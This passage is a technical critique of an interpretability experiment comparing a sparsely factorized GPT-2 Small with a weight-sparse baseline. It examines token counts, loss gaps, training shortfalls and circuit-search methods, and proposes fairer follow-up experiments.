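The token count leaves out GPT-2's pretraining. Thomas (2025) estimates in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28* that GPT-2's training text contained about 10 billion tokens. The model card *gpt2-124m-fineweb* puts the total GPT-2 trained on at about 100 billion tokens, which would mean several passes through the text. With pretraining included, the recovered side used 3 to 35 times as many tokens as the weight-sparse model, not 140 times fewer.

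Both networks also have a clearly higher loss than GPT-2. *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints*, the page that hosts the factorized models, lists the fine-tuned replacement's loss as 0.151 nats above the original's. This puts GPT-2's loss at about 3.29, which matches the FineWeb-Edu loss given in *gpt2-124m-fineweb*. GPT-2's perplexity is therefore about 27, compared with about 31 for the two sparse networks. The single-matrix comparison allowed methods to differ by only 0.001 nats, so a gap of 0.15 is large for a network meant to replace GPT-2.

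The replacement may differ from GPT-2 by more than the loss suggests. Fine-tuning trained it to predict FineWeb-Edu, not to reproduce GPT-2's predictions, and GPT-2 had trained on a different collection of web pages. Some of the improvement from 3.90 to 3.44 could therefore come from learning the new text. The KL divergence from GPT-2 would measure how well the replacement preserves the original's behavior. Without that measurement, one could equally call the fine-tuned network a designed network that started from GPT-2's weights, and the 0.15 nats would be its constraint gap rather than its replacement error.

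A dense model trained on the same text is a better reference for the weight-sparse model. The one in *gpt2-124m-fineweb* has GPT-2's dimensions and reached a loss of 3.08 nats after 7.3 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The weight-sparse model's loss is 0.37 nats higher, but it had trained on less than half as many tokens, so the sparsity constraint accounts for only part of that gap.

The weight counts match only inside the transformer blocks. The factorized model keeps GPT-2's dense token and position embeddings, which add 39.4 million weights. The weight-sparse model's embeddings are sparse and add only 12.4 million nonzero weights. With embeddings included, the weight-sparse model reaches the same loss with 39.2 million nonzero weights, about 40% fewer than the factorized model's 66.2 million.

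### The weight-sparse baseline

The baseline is a poor example of weight-sparse training. About 68% of the weights in its blocks are zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set 99.9% to zero in their sparsest models. An average MLP neuron in the baseline has about 480 connections, compared with about 10 per part in the string-closing circuit. The baseline also lacks the mild limit on activations that helped in the original models.

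The baseline's width is fixed at GPT-2's 768 residual channels, so it couldn't benefit from the extra width that improved both loss and circuit size for Gao and colleagues. At a density of 1%, its 26.77 million nonzero weights would require blocks with about 2.7 billion weight positions in total.

The normalization also differs. The baseline uses LayerNorm, which can turn a zero into a nonzero value. Gao and colleagues used a normalization that only rescales the channels, so that zeros stay zero.

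Yan and colleagues describe a single training recipe for the baseline, with one learning rate and one random seed, and report no tuning. Gao and colleagues tried several learning rates for every experiment and found that sparser networks need higher ones. The baseline's schedule raises the learning rate as the network becomes sparser, but nobody checked whether the starting rate suited this model.

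The baseline also hadn't finished training, whereas the factorized model had completed its fine-tuning schedule. The baseline was scheduled to train on 5.0 billion tokens and reach a final density of 20%, but Yan and colleagues evaluated it after 2.88 billion, when its density had fallen to 31.5% and matched the factorized model's. By the published formula, its learning rate was still about 76% of its peak. Language models usually improve noticeably as the learning rate falls to zero, so a run designed to finish at 31.5% density would probably have reached a lower loss with the same number of tokens.

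### Why two circuits may have failed

The near-zero necessity on two tasks could mean that the weight-sparse model's circuits were bad, but it could also mean that the model couldn't do the tasks. Yan and colleagues measure necessity as

drop = Q(full model) − Q(model without the circuit),

where Q is the average output score of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. If the full model can't do the task, Q is near zero from the start and ablation has nothing to damage. Sufficiency has the same problem, because it is Q for the circuit divided by Q for the full model, and a ratio with a denominator near zero means little. The appendices don't give Q for the complete weight-sparse model on any of the tasks.

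The baseline may not have learned the indirect-object task. Tigges and colleagues found that the attention heads that copy the correct name emerged in the Pythia models after 2 to 8 billion tokens, and the baseline was trained on 2.9 billion. The comparison is rough because the baseline's weights were updated about 16 times as often per token, and sparsity may also change how fast a network learns. The baseline may also have been trained on too little Python to learn the docstring task.

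The circuits could have failed even if the model did both tasks well. Circuits in the weight-sparse model could include only its 36,864 MLP neurons, not attention or residual channels. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small mainly to attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from that name, and a third group copies the other name. If the weight-sparse model works similarly, ablating MLP neurons would leave most of this mechanism intact. The docstring task also requires information from earlier in the text, which only attention can move.

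The successes fit this explanation too. The baseline's circuits succeeded on the pronoun task, which Tigges and colleagues describe as dominated by MLPs. The factorized GPT-2 has units in its attention matrices, so its circuits could include the attention steps that the baseline's circuits had to leave out.

Yan and colleagues also used a different search method, ranking units by a first-order estimate of their effect instead of training masks. When Gao and colleagues compared the two approaches, training masks produced much smaller circuits at every target loss. Using the same ranking for both networks is consistent, but the ranking may suit one network better than the other.

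### Which conclusions hold up

The experiment shows that someone who already has GPT-2 Small can turn it into a network with about a third of its block weights nonzero, using 20.6 million tokens and raising the loss by 0.15 nats. Getting a network this sparse does not seem to require training one from scratch. The single-matrix results also support using sparse factors instead of dense ones to get circuits with few connections, although the model's own neurons might work just as well.

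The experiment doesn't establish that recovered parts are better than designed ones, or that weight-sparse networks lack good circuits for the two failed tasks. It also provides little evidence about readability. Yan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label units from a greater-than circuit. Of the six highlighted units, four have labels related to numbers or measurements. But the labels came from only 2,048 tokens of Wikipedia text, and the published excerpts are mostly about lobsters and contain many lengths and dates. Yan and colleagues didn't label the weight-sparse model's neurons for comparison.

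The easiest next step is to measure the complete weight-sparse model's performance on all four tasks and repeat the circuit search with attention channels included. If the model can't do the indirect-object task, the failure came from training. If it can and the new circuit passes, the original search was at fault. The published checkpoints don't include the weight-sparse model, so other researchers would have to train it again.

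To settle the larger question, researchers would need to train a new dense model and a new weight-sparse model on the same text until both could do all the tasks, then factorize the dense one. The weight-sparse model would need a tuned learning rate, a limit on activations and a completed schedule, and it should be allowed to be wider. For both models, researchers would count embeddings and use trained masks over attention and MLP units. They should also test several densities, from about 30% down to 0.1%.

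The ranking could easily change across that range of densities. SWD has to approximate weights that weren't trained to be sparse, and at 31.5% density this already raised the loss by about 0.6 nats before fine-tuning. A network trained under a sparsity constraint can adapt to it from the start, so designed parts probably have their best chance of ranking higher at the densities this experiment didn't test.
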